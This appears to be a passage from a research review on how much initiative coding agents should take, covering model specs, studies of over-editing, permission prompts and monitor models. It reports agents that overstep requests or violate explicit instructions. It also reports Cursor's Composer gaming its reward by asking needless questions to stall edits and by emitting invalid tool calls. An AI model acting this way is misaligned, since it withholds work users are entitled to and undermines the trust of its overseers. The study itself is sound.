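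The agent could instead fix the bug and add a sentence about the library. Reading the sentence takes the developer 10 seconds, and if she wants the upgrade, asking for it takes two of the 30 minutes she would have saved. Mentioning the library therefore saves her about 17 minutes on average, compared with about 4 for upgrading it unasked. Upgrading unasked is better only if the chance that she wants it is above 94%.

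Asking the developer a question is different from mentioning something, because the agent stops work until it gets an answer. If the developer has gone to lunch, the question could delay the fix by an hour. It makes sense to ask only when the answer would change what the agent does next.

| What the agent finds | Best default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| The date bug | Fix it | Ask if it isn't clear what the due date should be |
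| The outdated library | Mention it after the fix | Ask first if the fix requires the upgrade |
| The misleading name | Mention it in the same message | Ignore it if the project's instructions say to leave names alone |

Renaming the function changes every file that uses it, which gives the developer more to review, and it could also break programs outside the project. The name is still worth mentioning because it could mislead the next person who works on the code. A name that is merely ugly isn't worth mentioning, because people will learn to skip the agent's list if it includes twenty oddities after every fix.

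### Written rules on initiative

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and summarises the main changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and the version compared here is from January 2026.

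| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the task | Control side effects and tell the user about them | Stay within what the user has asked for and authorised |
| Volunteering information | Check with the user about an opportunity she might want | Share what she would probably want to know, including other bugs |
| Raising concerns | Point out consequences she may have overlooked, then leave the decision to her | Say when a plan seems mistaken, then respect her decision |

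In a case almost identical to the bug-fix example, Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. OpenAI's guidance is more general but leads to a similar result. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning would rule out upgrading the library on a guess.

The documents differ more in how they limit side effects. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. In this update it moved the rule on side effects from the top level, which nobody outside the company can override, to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and asks it to behave like a conscientious professional. A ranked rule makes the model's behaviour easier to predict,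 while judgement may work better in cases nobody anticipated.

Both companies also want agents to keep working when instructions are incomplete. OpenAI expects them to fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic suggests that during long tasks Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as making choices that are easy to reverse, but should pause before doing anything destructive.

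These are statements of intent, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its document. Users also write their own limits. *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 coding sessions, gives examples such as "only analyze; do not modify the code" and "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me". Agents don't reliably obey such limits, as the next studies show.

### How often do agents do more than asked?

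The answer depends on what counts as doing more than necessary. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches, or sets of code changes, by 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On a standard set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation, which many developers would welcome. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's.

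But tests don't cover everything a program should do. When Goel and colleagues added a check on behaviour, agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than developers to 4.5 points worse. That check is partly based on the developer's patch when deciding which changes are needed, so it probably favours developers. Overall, agents and developers seem to write similar amounts of unneeded code on these tasks.

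Reviewers can't safely skip the unneeded code, because 89% of the blocks the researchers checked changed how the program behaved. The amount of unneeded code varies a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude left 0.34.

Asking the agent to clean up afterwards helps only a little. When the researchers told models to justify every change and drop any they couldn't justify, the models removed about 36% of the unneeded blocks, but about a third of what they removed was needed. A more aggressive method, which removed any block that the available tests didn't require, removed 67% of the unneeded blocks but broke 11% of the patches.

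Unlike benchmarks, records of real sessions can show whether users minded the extra work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for complaints and corrections and found 16,118 breakdowns. In 10% of these, the agent had gone beyond the request, for example by changing code when the user had only asked a question about it. In 38%, it had violated an explicit instruction. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of breakdowns involving overreach fell, while the share involving violated instructions rose.

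About 90% of the breakdowns only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and just 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. These figures are reassuring, but they cover only problems that developers noticed and mentioned in the chat, so they leave out unwanted edits that nobody has found yet.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits. People also push back against ordinary bugs, so these figures overstate how much agents overreach. The two studies draw partly on the same collection of sessions. Neither represents all users, because most of the developers had chosen to publish their logs.

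In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they step in because an agent has changed more than they requested, and 65% because it has misunderstood the task.

### When asking becomes too attractive

Even if acting unasked is risky, having agents ask more questions may not be the solution. Cursor trains its agent Composer partly on users' reactions to its work, and part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

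To see why this happens, suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking scores better. Asking scores better whenever the chance is below 50%, even if the question is pointless and the user would rather see an attempt. If a question earned −0.3 instead, the model would ask only when the chance was below 35%.

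Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favored further questions without limit. If Cursor hadn't changed it, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and adjusted the reward, though it doesn't explain how.

There was a similar gap in how Cursor handled tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally left invalid calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to produce them on tasks it would probably fail, because doing so avoided a likely penalty.

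This doesn't mean that today's agents ask too much. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. But *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, from Digital Watch, reports that in Anthropic's own data the agent paused more often than people interrupted it. The studies cover different users and probably different tasks. Neither count shows whether the questions were useful.

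### Permission prompts and alert fatigue

False alarms from agents wear people out much as false alerts do. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

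The company got better evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful in real work. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if repeated prompts make people less attentive.

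Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that, among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's alternative is a second model that checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The experiment doesn't show how often it would block safe ones, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. In August 2026 the company made checking by the second model the default for new sessions on several plans, but people who had pinned a different setting kept it. Cursor has a similar system and reports that about 7% of chats using it are interrupted at least once.

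### Better moments to check in

Task boundaries also seem to be good moments for agents to check in. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so timing can't explain the whole gap. But users see the plan before the agent has changed anything, when a correction takes little work. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Developers were also fairly receptive to reviews after a commit, so the end of a task is a natural time to mention the outdated library.

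Feedback from agents' users is as hard to interpret as a press of Tab. Cursor tracks whether an agent's edits persist in the code, a measure with the same flaw as retained text. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept a larger share of what the agents produced. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the code was better or that users checked it less carefully.

A completion tool can learn by showing a random few of the suggestions it would normally withhold, but an agent shouldn't upgrade libraries at random to find out whether users object. It could instead mention a random sample of the upgrades it would otherwise not have mentioned, which would provide similar information without changing the project.

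Personal settings may also matter more for agents than for code completion, where knowing who the programmer was barely improved predictions but knowing what she was doing helped a lot. When Wu and colleagues asked how much freedom developers give their agents, differences between people explained 28% of the variation and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and broad activities are a cruder measure than what someone is doing at a particular moment. Still, it seems reasonable to let each developer choose how much an agent may do unasked, as long as every developer's agent must get approval before deleting data that has no backup.
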